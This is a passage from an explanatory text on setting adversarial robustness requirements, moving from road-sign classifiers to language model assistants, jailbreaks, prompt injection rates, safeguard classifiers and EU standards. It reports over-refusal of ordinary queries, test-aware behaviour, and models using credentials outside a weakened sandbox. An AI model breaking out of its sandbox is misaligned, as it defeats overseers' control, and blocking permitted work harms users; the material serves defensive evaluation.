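The space of possible images has far too many cells to check, so Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, divided that smaller space into cells, and tested only the most probable ones. For CIFAR-10, they tested 23,000 cells at 6.7 seconds each, or about 43 hours in total. The estimated failure probability was 3.7% for MNIST, compared with an ordinary test error of 2.4%, and 23.4% for CIFAR-10, compared with 8.5%. Neither estimate has a margin of error. The CIFAR-10 estimate is probably a poor forecast of failures in use, because the random changes could be as large as the distance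 between classes permits, and cameras seldom add that much noise.

The method depends on six assumptions:

- The estimates for different cells are independent of each other.
- Inputs with different correct labels are always some minimum distance apart, and the data are good enough to measure it.
- The data represent the inputs the model will meet. Training sets often don't, because their makers collect similar numbers of each class.
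- Every cell has a single correct label.
- In every cell, the model does better than random guessing.
- Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.

The fifth is the most worrying. When a cell contains no labelled example, the method treats the model's most frequent answer as the correct label. A model that misclassifies nearly every input in such a cell is therefore scored as nearly perfect there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking people to label inputs from suspicious regions.

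The last assumption rules out attackers, who look for the worst point in a cell. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) covers only natural changes because, as a footnote explains, it is hard to predict attackers' behaviour with a distribution over inputs. The paper also cites older software in which about a third of the bugs would each take 5,000 years of normal use to appear, and argues against spending a testing budget on them. That advice is sensible for weather and noise, but an attacker who finds such a bug can trigger it repeatedly.

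The car maker can still use the profile for attacks if it estimates an attack rate for each kind of sign and uses robust error for attacked signs. Suppose 2% of the signs that cars meet are stop signs, one stop sign in 1,000 is altered, and the sign reader misreads 30% of those. This adds 0.0006 percentage points to the overall failure probability of 1.3%. In a fleet that reads a billion signs a year, that is 6,000 misread stop signs. The car maker should therefore report failures under attack separately, because they barely change the total.

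### Cheaper ways to stop an attack

Robust training is only one way to make attacks unsuccessful or unprofitable. Samsinger and colleagues suggest raising the attacker's costs, reducing the gain from a successful attack, or increasing the penalty for a failed one. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* notes that a model could refuse to classify an input that seems manipulated. This may give the defender another option, which Samsinger and colleagues' game excludes by requiring an answer for every input.

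For the sign reader, refusing means showing the driver no sign. Suppose a missing reading does a fifth as much harm as a wrong one, and consider two cheaper measures. An input check flags 60% of attacked pictures and 1% of unaltered ones, and the car ignores flagged pictures. Alternatively, the car withholds any reading that disagrees with its map, which is right about 97% of signs. The harm per 100 signs would then be as follows, counting a misreading as 1 and assuming that the reader and the map never make the same mistake:

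| System | Unaltered signs | Attacked signs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reader | 1.0 | 95 |
| Robust reader | 5.0 | 30 |
| Ordinary reader with input check | 1.2 | 50 |
| Ordinary reader with map | 0.8 | 19 |
| Robust reader with map | 1.6 | 6.4 |

The input check stops fewer attacks than robust training, but it does so little harm on unaltered signs that it is worth using at attack rates of 0.4% or more, compared with 5.8% for robust training. However, attackers adapt, and large enough perturbations got past a similar check in the robot vision system that rejected unfamiliar pictures. If the input check caught only 10% of attacks designed to evade it, the break-even rate would rise to 2.5%, still lower than for robust training.

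The map does better than robust training in both columns, and it is useful even if nobody attacks because it also catches ordinary misreadings. A second sensor has the same advantage if it fails for different reasons than the camera. A second camera might not help, because the same sticker could fool both. The map misses some speed limits, such as temporary ones at roadworks, and an attacker who knows about the map will target those signs.

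Query limits and fees work against attackers who need many tries. At a tenth of a cent per query, an attack that uses 12,000 queries costs $12, so it isn't worth making for a gain of $5. But six tries with simple changes were typically enough to break the defended digit model, and they would cost less than a cent. Attackers can also avoid the fee by practising on a substitute model. In Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, perturbations made on one ordinary network reduced another ordinary network's accuracy to zero. The robust network kept an accuracy of 64.2% even when the substitute was another robust network. Against attackers who have to use a substitute, b is therefore 64.2 and the break-even rate falls from 15.7% to 11%, so keeping a model secret can make robust training more worthwhile.

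Human review is too slow for a moving car, but it suits decisions that can wait. Suppose a bank's software reads cheques and flags 2% of them for a clerk to review, at $1 per review. This costs $20 for every 1,000 cheques the software reads. If review catches half of the altered cheques, and each missed one costs $500, it saves an average of $250 per altered cheque. Review therefore pays for itself if more than 8 in every 100,000 cheques are altered.

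These measures also change the value of robust training. The map leaves the robust reader's break-even rate at 5.8%, because it cuts the reader's drawbacks and benefits in the same proportion, to about a fifth of their previous size. With smaller benefits, robust training may no longer justify its fixed costs, such as computing time and extra data. The car maker should therefore add the map first and then decide whether to pay for a more robust reader.

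## Setting a requirement for language models and agents

Suppose the car maker also offers customers an assistant built on a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text. The assistant answers questions about cars. It is also an agent, meaning it can take actions. It reads incoming email, looks up customer records and books repairs. Some people will try to misuse it, so it needs a robustness requirement as much as the sign reader does. But the car maker can't state that requirement as a distance.

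### Why distances fail for text

A perturbation budget for images assumes that a small change leaves the correct answer unchanged. In text, a small change can reverse it. Changing one letter turns "Do not pay this invoice" into "Do now pay this invoice". "Please hold off on this bill" shares only one word with the original but means almost the same. A budget large enough to cover this harmless rewording would also cover the one-letter change, and so would require the assistant to treat two opposite instructions alike.

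Engineers can still measure how much ordinary rewording a model tolerates. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) does this for models that write code. It generates variants of a task description and tries them in order of distance from the original, closest first, until the model fails. For a picture, the largest safe change and the smallest harmful one are practically the same size, because there is always another picture in between. Text variants have gaps between them, so a model might cope with one at a distance of 0.10 and fail on the next, at 0.14. The paper therefore reports separate averages for the largest safe distance and the smallest harmful one. The four models tested were older, and they tolerated less rewording on complex tasks than on simple ones.

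A more basic problem is that attacks often have no original input. An attacker who alters a picture of a road sign starts from a correctly labeled picture, but one who wants harmful advice from an assistant can write anything, so there is nothing to measure a distance from. This is the unconstrained attacker in the table from Gilmer and colleagues. A requirement for this attacker can specify only their access and number of tries.

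### The attacker's effort as the budget

The budget can instead be the attacker's effort. This is naturally measured in attempts for a program that sends thousands of messages, and in hours for a person who looks for a way past the safeguards by hand. Skill and money also matter, since an expert may find in a day an attack that a beginner would never find, and someone with money may be able to buy one that works. The robustness curve then plots attack success rate against effort.

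*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these units. The attacker has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The curve plots the number of harmful requests that the assistant fulfils against the time the attacker spends on getting past the safeguards. Testers grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model gives without safeguards, so a partly helpful answer counts as a fraction of a fulfilled request.

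The simplest curve assumes that every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of all the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attack attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. Keeping that chance to 1% after 1,000 attempts would require a success rate of about 0.001% per attempt. A model that resists 99.9% of attacks therefore offers little protection against someone who can automate them.

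Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts, but one who faces some situations that are much harder than others does worse. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success in 1% of situations and no chance in the rest. The first attempt still succeeds 0.1% of the time, but after 1,000 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 1% of situations.

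Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports both ends of such a curve for Claude Opus 4.7. On a benchmark of attacks on agents, roughly 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate rose to 5–6% after 100 attempts that could build on one another. If the attempts were independent and each had a 0.1% chance of success, the rate would be 9.5%. The measured rate may be lower because some targets are harder to attack than others, or because the 0.1% is rounded, since a true rate of 0.06% would give nearly 6%. The car maker should therefore set a maximum attack success rate for a stated number of attempts and have testers measure it at that number, because a rate calculated from single attempts can be far off.

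Unlike a pixel budget, effort produces results that attackers can share. If one person spends 100 hours finding a method and publishes it, the next person needs only a few minutes to use it. A curve measured before the model's release can therefore be out of date within a day.

### Two requirements with different victims

The assistant has to refuse harmful requests from its users. It also has to ignore hostile instructions that somebody has planted in the material it reads (prompt injection). The car maker needs a separate requirement for each.

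With harmful requests, the user is the attacker and the victims are usually other people. How many failures are tolerable depends on how much help the user needs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject. A non-expert attempting something complex needs many detailed answers and can't tell which are wrong, so one leaked answer adds little, while a universal jailbreak in effect removes the safeguards. This reasoning doesn't cover harms for which a single answer is enough, and Clymer and colleagues say that their own approach is difficult to justify for those harms too.

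An attacker can plant instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, without ever speaking to the agent. The victim is the user or company whose permissions the agent has, and one successful attack can be enough to send a customer's records to the wrong person. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the attack success rate against its browser agent from 23.6% to 11.2% in 123 test cases. Willison (2025) called the lower figure "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should let such an agent act unattended without fully reliable protection. Anthropic later wrote that a 1% success rate still carries meaningful risk.

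A model can improve on one requirement and get worse on the other, and an overall robustness score would hide this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model yet on an outside benchmark for planted instructions, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

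### From hours of effort to a tolerable risk

A developer still has to decide how much effort is enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* gives five steps. As Clymer and colleagues apply them, the developer describes the attacker and the harm, lists the safeguards, tests them before and after release, and uses the evidence to argue that the remaining risk is low enough.

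Their way of getting from test results to risk starts with people who are paid to get past the safeguards. Banning these testers' accounts would interrupt the work, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time that a new account would cost. The yearly risk is then

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of people who try each year, D the damage from one success, p(t) the chance of success after t days, and f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to spend. The risk due to the assistant is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant at all. (In the paper's formula for the second of these, p(t) is the curve for the assistant without safeguards, evidently by mistake.)

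Safeguards lower the risk by making a harmful project take longer, so fewer people finish it. Suppose a project takes 100 requests at five a day, and anyone who finishes has a 4% chance of success. Without safeguards, the project takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, it takes 80, with the same 4% chance at the end. Assume that half of those who try would spend 20 days but only one in ten would spend 80, and that anyone who stops early fails. The safeguards then reduce the average chance of success from 2% to 0.4%. If that chance is 0.3% without any assistant, the assistant adds 1.7 percentage points without safeguards and 0.1 with them. With 50 people trying each year, that is 0.85 extra successes a year without safeguards and 0.05 with them.

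The developer can set a requirement by running the calculation backwards. If the developer tolerates one extra success in ten years, the assistant may add at most 0.2 percentage points to each person's chance of success, for a total of 0.5%. Since finishing gives a 4% chance of success, no more than one person in eight may be willing to finish. The safeguards must therefore add enough time to deter at least seven in eight.

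Clymer and colleagues also ask what happens if the safeguards suddenly stop working. In their example simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need a long time to do damage. A developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would be fast enough. They call the one-month limit arbitrary, and it would be far too long for a harm that takes only days.

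The weak point is that experts have to estimate how many people would try and how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues describe the result as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is still better than a number of hours alone, because a critic can see which estimate to dispute.

### What tests of refusal have found

The best-documented safeguards of this kind are Anthropic's classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers and block harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a model guarded by an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. A later version, which Sharma and colleagues checked with automated tests, refused an additional 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23.7% more computing.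 Summaries of this work usually report these figures alongside the results of the human attacks, but the version that people attacked refused far more ordinary requests.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four systems, the first of which was their own implementation of the earlier design. They counted a flaw as high-risk if one method got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

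| System | High-risk flaws found | Test queries | Flaws per million queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap check first, costly check if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
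| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model, compared with about 24% for the earlier design. It adds so little because its first check reuses calculations the guarded model has already made, and only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second classifier.

The gain in robustness is less certain than the saving. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 flaws on average, but one or none about 12% of the time, so luck could account for the difference. Whether testers find a universal jailbreak also depends on their skill and how long they spend. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Four methods got answers to all eight questions from the earlier design, after 27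 hours on average.

Any safeguard can look robust by refusing everything, so a requirement also needs to limit wrongly refused requests. When Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers, they first set each to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations and then counted the attacks that got through. The car maker could use the same procedure with its customers' questions.

A safeguard wrongly blocks more requests when the permitted work is closer to the forbidden work. The final system in the table covered weapons of mass destruction and refused one request in 2,000. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, also had to block risky work in computer security and a broad range of biology. The blogger thezvi estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that something like 5% of ordinary queries set off its safeguards. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the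 most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" set them off, though Anthropic soon fixed that case.

Anthropic knowingly accepted that Fable 5.1 would block some harmless requests. According to its system card, the model's greater skill at computer security called for a wider safety margin. The company reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the next version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, with safeguards that Anthropic considers equally robust. An older model answers the blocked requests, so a user whose request is wrongly blocked still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one.

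A developer can also set different requirements for different users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Everyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards, while organisations in security or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Because applicants are checked, Mythos needs less adversarial robustness than it would if everyone could use it.

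### What tests of planted instructions have found

Agents have become much harder to mislead. Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker had a 1.4% success rate against a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general external test, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor. The browser result is strong, but zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%.

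The 1.4% is a share of attempts, and the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would succeed at least once in 76% of the environments. If the successes were concentrated in a few environments, the attacker would fail in nearly all the others. A buyer should therefore ask for both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of environments where at least one does.

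Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the last figure to 57.1%. Neither result is much evidence of how robust the car maker's assistant is, because that assistant reads email, so the car maker has to test it on email.

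Buyers can't easily compare suppliers on this point. According to another VentureBeat comparison, by spring 2026 Anthropic had published results for four kinds of task, with different numbers of attempts. OpenAI had published a single score for one kind of task, based on known attacks. Google had published no test of planted instructions for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta relied on a set of 97 agent tasks.

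### Model size and safety training

It would be convenient if larger models were reliably more robust, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's tests of its browser agent included models of three sizes:

| Model | Success rate, model alone | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 (medium) | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| Opus 4.5 (large) | 8.0% | 1.4% |

The largest model did best, but the medium one did no better than the small one. The safeguards made far more difference than size. The models also differ in their training, so the table can't isolate the effect of size.

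Safety training on its own can leave a model vulnerable to jailbreaks. In automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, a model without classifiers refused only 14% of jailbreak attempts, and adding classifiers raised this to over 95%. More training can also make a model refuse more legitimate requests as it refuses more harmful ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it also refused more legitimate ones.

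Newer models aren't always more robust either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking planted instructions, and the researchers thought the system card played down this decline. The car maker should repeat its tests whenever its supplier changes the model, even if the new one scores higher on everything else.

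Another difficulty is that capable models may recognise a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The argument by Clymer and colleagues depends on models behaving the same way in tests as in use.

### Predicting rare failures from small tests

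The assistant may answer millions of messages a year, while testers try a few thousand, so a failure too rare to appear in the test can still happen every week in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate the risk of such failures before they occur.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, for example by asking it many times. A query that fails once in 1,000 tries would look safe in an ordinary test. If the queries in use have failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure is

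1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

which is the earlier formula without the assumption that all attempts are equally likely to succeed.

Most of the risk usually comes from the few worst queries, and these get worse as the number of queries grows. With every tenfold increase, the negative logarithm of the highest failure probability shrinks by roughly the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 fails 0.01% of the time and the worst in 1,000 fails 0.1% of the time. The negative natural logarithms are 9.21 and 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 5.18 and then 3.89, which predict failure rates of about 0.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test instead of two points.

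The forecasts used 900 queries to predict the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of those about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is good for a hundredfold extrapolation but too coarse for setting a precise requirement. If the forecast is 0.1%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, so a cautious buyer would require a forecast ten times lower than the rate they can tolerate.

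The forecasts assume that queries after deployment resemble those in the test. This is reasonable for customers who stumble on a failure, but not for attackers who change their approach after each refusal, whom the study left out. Jones and colleagues also checked extrapolations of at most a thousandfold, much less than going from a test to billions of real queries requires. They suggest continuing the measurements after release, when the highest failure probability measured so far can serve as a warning that a failure is getting close.

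### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Some tolerable rates are too low for anyone to demonstrate. Suppose the assistant reads a million emails a month and 100 of them contain planted instructions. If it can open every customer record and send email to any address, one success might cost $2 million. To keep the average loss below $1,000 a month, the success rate must not exceed

1,000 / (100 × 2,000,000) = 0.0005%.

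Confirming this at 95% confidence would take about 600,000 independent tests without a single failure.

The car maker could instead restrict the agent's permissions so that it sees only the record of the customer who wrote the email, replies only to that customer, and proposes appointments that a member of staff confirms. If the worst outcome is then a wasted appointment that costs $50, the same calculation allows an attack success rate of 20%, which is easy to test.

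These limits have to come from the software around the model. Instructing a model not to open other customers' records only makes it less likely to do so, but giving it an account without access to them makes it impossible. Anthropic likewise says that training, instructions and classifiers influence what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it can do. One of its automatic checks catches roughly 83% of an agent's overeager actions before they take effect and misses the rest. When the surrounding software restricts its coding agent tightly enough, Anthropic lets the agent work without a person approving each step.

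The perimeter also needs a robustness requirement, because the agent may try to get past it even when nobody has misled it. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs), and most could be solved only by breaking out. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The car maker's testers should therefore attack the permissions as well as the model, although a properly built sandbox should hold better than the weakened one.

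Restricting an agent's permissions lowers the required robustness only when the harm comes from the agent's actions. If the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for a weapon, limiting which records the assistant can open doesn't prevent the harm. Some agents also need dangerous permissions to be useful. An assistant that pays suppliers must be able to move money, but the car maker can cap the amount, restrict payments to known accounts and have a person approve the rest. The model then has to be robust enough for whatever loss remains possible within those limits.

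## Writing the requirement down and checking it

Once a company has decided how much robustness it needs, it has to write the requirement in a form that a buyer, tester or regulator can check. As of late 2026, none of the main laws or technical standards supplies a figure that the company could copy.

### What law and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems. These include some biometric systems and other listed uses, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The article doesn't specify what level is appropriate.

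Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions adversarial examples under cybersecurity and deals with errors and faults in a separate paragraph. A provider, usually the company that develops the system, could miss the mention of adversarial examples by reading only the paragraph on faults. The article requires providers to state a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its robust accuracy, so a buyer who wants that figure has to ask for it in the contract. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares these provisions with machine learning research, to bring the legal and technical vocabularies closer together.

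Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

Motor vehicles are among the products that Article 15 doesn't cover directly. Corresponding requirements are to be added to the laws for those products "in due course", so the car maker can't yet look up its final duties.

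Harmonised standards are meant to turn the AI Act into technical specifications. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on them lists robustness as one of ten areas for which the Commission has requested standards. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that follows it complies with the law, unless they can prove otherwise.

The robustness standard is far from that point. In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI agency, offers a non-binding guide that refers readers to a joint draft on accuracy and robustness. But DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute, now lists robustness as a separate part, begun only on 4 August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's draft on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, may matter more for adversarial examples and is planned for publication on 12 January 2027. According to Digital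 Policy Alert, a standard on quality management came into force on 14 October 2026, but a company with good quality management can still choose a bad budget.

The European standards bodies have also shortened their procedure. They skip the final vote on a draft if the consultation goes well, and deal with comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The first edition of a standard may therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

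The international ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks, but not how much robustness to require. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) gives background on existing methods. Part 2, which Europe plans to adopt unchanged as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, explains how to select and apply formal methods, which prove properties mathematically. Part 3, still a draft at ISO/IEC, does the same for statistical methods.

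Owotogbe and colleagues note that the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and covers qualities such as reliability, security and resilience. They conclude that neither the framework nor the AI Act specifies how to audit robustness.

The provider therefore has to choose the number and justify it. Under the AI Act, the provider must demonstrate in its technical documentation that a high-risk system complies, and a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

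Standards should not fill this gap with one number for everybody. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on what has to stay stable, which perturbations the system faces and where it operates, and that the planned standards are too general to reflect this. Owotogbe and colleagues likewise advise standards bodies not to mandate a single test or threshold. A perturbation budget of 8/255 set by law would be modest for CIFAR-10 and close to the limit for traffic signs. But a provider who may choose any number can choose an easy one, so a standard should at least require the provider to justify its choice with a reason that outsiders can dispute.

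### What an auditor would ask

The October 2026 study by Owotogbe and colleagues is a useful guide to what such a defence should contain. They drew 43 requirements for audit frameworks from 74 papers and added a 44th, on components from outside suppliers, in response to comments from the 128 practitioners who rated the list.

Several of the 44 demands concern the criterion for passing. Of the practitioners, 83% agreed with the demand for standardised measures, including rules for accepting a result, and 86% agreed with the demand for thresholds suited to the field. Domain experts should help set the criterion before testing begins, so that it isn't chosen to suit the results. The auditor should also record a test program's settings and the reasons for them, which would reveal whether a budget was just the software's default.

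The auditor should define the scope of the audit by stating the system, the test conditions, the intended use and any exclusions. They should also report what they were not allowed to inspect and how this weakens the conclusion. If the sign reader relies on another company's map, the audit has to cover what happens when that map is wrong or changes.

The ratings are weak evidence that these requirements work. Only 8% of the people invited replied, and about four in five of those who took part had at most three years' experience of assessing robustness. A requirement such as documenting an audit's limitations is also easy to agree with. Nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit or checked whether two auditors who use them reach the same conclusion. They are a good checklist for finding gaps, but they don't include a way to calculate a budget or a pass mark.

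### The road-sign reader from start to finish

The car maker can calculate its pass marks by working through the decision step by step. All the figures in this example are invented except the published distance between traffic signs.

The sign reader works in daylight on German roads. It shows the driver the speed limit and any stop sign but doesn't control the brakes. The fleet passes a billion signs a year, and someone has tampered with one in 100,000 of them, so cars meet an altered sign 10,000 times a year. The attackers use stickers that cover up to a fifth of a sign's face and leave it readable to passing drivers. They own a car of this model but can't get into its computer.

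The car maker next works out the largest changes the model should have to withstand. The closest published pair of pictures showing different traffic signs is 0.07 apart under the ℓ∞ norm, which puts the limit for pixel changes at half that distance, about 9/255. The car maker finds a pair only 14/255 apart among its own 500,000 legible daylight pictures, so it sets its limit at 7/255. For stickers, it asks designers to change the apparent meaning of 200 signs by covering a fifth of each. Drivers misread 34 of these signs, and the test must not penalize the model for misreading such signs.

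It then trains three readers and attacks each of them. These are the shares of pictures they read correctly (invented):

| Reader | Unaltered | Stickers on 5% of the face | Stickers on 10% | Stickers on 20% | Pixel changes of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0% | 81% | 62% | 40% | 5% |
| Trained on stickers | 98.6% | 95% | 91% | 85% | 21% |
| Trained on stickers and pixel changes | 96.2% | 94% | 92% | 88% | 74% |

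The car maker judges a misreading under attack to be 2,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one, because an attacker can choose a dangerous place. The next table gives the yearly harm, measured in millions of ordinary misreadings. Its last column shows the total if the car maker assumes a ratio of 500 instead.

| Reader | Unaltered signs | Altered signs | Total | Total if the ratio is 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
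| Ordinary | 10.0 | 12.0 | 22.0 | 13.0 |
| Trained on stickers | 14.0 | 3.0 | 17.0 | 14.8 |
| Trained on stickers and pixel changes | 38.0 | 2.4 | 40.4 | 38.6 |

At a ratio of 2,000, the reader trained on stickers is the best choice. By the break-even formula, it beats the ordinary reader if someone has altered more than one sign in 225,000. At a ratio of 500, the break-even rate is one in 56,000, which is above the assumed attack rate, so the car maker should keep the ordinary reader and drop the sticker clause. The choice changes at a ratio of about 890. To justify the clause, the car maker doesn't need an exact ratio, only good reason to think it is higher than that.

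The third reader is the only one that meets the earlier example requirement of 70% at 4/255. With it, the car maker would have to accept 24 million more misreadings a year than with the second reader, mostly to resist an attacker who can't reach the pixels. The pixel clause therefore no longer has a pass mark. The supplier still reports the figures, because a sudden drop between versions may be an early sign of trouble.

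The same calculation helps to set the pass marks. A reader that gets 98.2% of unaltered signs and 80% of stickered signs right does 18 + 4 = 22 million units of harm, exactly as much as the ordinary reader. A reader that only just meets both limits isn't worth the trouble, but any reader that beats them is. The final wording might be:

> The sign reader names the correct class for at least 98.2% of daylight pictures of German road signs. For at least 80% of these pictures, it also names the correct class whatever stickers an attacker with complete knowledge of the model adds, provided the stickers cover at most a fifth of the sign's face and at least nine in ten drivers still read the sign correctly. On a test track, fewer than 10% of sign-and-sticker combinations make the car show the wrong sign or no sign, measured separately for stop signs and speed limits. The supplier also reports the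 share of pictures the sign reader gets right under pixel changes of up to 2/255, 4/255 and 7/255 (ℓ∞ norm), without a pass mark. The requirement excludes dusk, night, snow on signs and attackers inside the car's computer. Results apply only to the tested version of the model, software and camera.

The requirement includes the track clause because the first two clauses count single pictures, while the threat model covers what the car as a whole shows. The clause sets a separate limit for each type of sign so that good results on speed-limit signs can't hide a failure on stop signs.

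### The acceptance test

The supplier first freezes the version it will deliver. An outside tester then collects pictures that the supplier has never seen, each of a different sign, and attacks the sign reader. To check the attack itself, the tester lets the stickers cover the whole sign, which should make every attack succeed. Drivers look at the altered signs that the sign reader got wrong. If a sticker makes too many drivers misread the sign, the tester discards it and searches for another.

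| Clause | Sample | The reader passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered signs, at least 98.2% correct | 10,000 pictures | it misreads at most 157 |
| Stickers, at least 80% correct | 2,000 pictures | it gets at least 1,630 right |
| Track test, attacks succeed in fewer than 10% of combinations | 61 combinations for stop signs and 61 for speed limits | at most 2 attacks succeed in each group |

These pass marks are stricter than the requirement because a sample can flatter a reader. If its true accuracy under stickers is exactly 80%, it has about an even chance of getting 1,600 or more of the 2,000 pictures right. The stricter rule reduces that chance to 5%:

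| True accuracy under stickers | Chance of passing at 1,600 | Chance of passing at 1,630 |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 51% | 5% |
| 81% | 88% | 29% |
| 82% | 99% | 73% |
| 83% | almost 100% | 97% |

The supplier needs a true accuracy of about 83% to be confident of passing. A larger sample would narrow the gap between this figure and the required accuracy. The gap is wide on the track, where each combination takes time to test. A car that stickers fool in only 3% of combinations still has a 28% chance of failing in each group. The results of Wang and colleagues' tests of commercial cars, in which attacks succeeded in two of 30 combinations, would not meet this standard either. If those combinations were a random sample, the true success rate of the attacks could be almost 20%.

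The calculation assumes that the pictures are independent. Suppose the 2,000 pictures show only 100 signs, 20 times each, and results for the same sign have a correlation of 0.5. They are then equivalent to about 2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 190 independent pictures, and the pass mark would have to rise from 81.5% to about 85%. The reader trained on stickers would then fail about half the time.

Repeated attempts also make the test easier to pass. A reader at exactly 80% has a 5% chance of passing once, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five tests, even with fresh pictures each time. Reusing the pictures would be worse, since the supplier could train on the ones the reader got wrong. The contract should therefore allow a second attempt only after the supplier has changed the reader and explained the change.

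### When to test again

Passing covers one version under the conditions of the test. Owotogbe and colleagues want a new assessment at planned intervals and after important changes, and 84% of their practitioners agreed. One warned against reassessing after every minor change, which seems right if the requirement says in advance what each event calls for:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes a stronger sticker attack | The sticker test, using the new attack |
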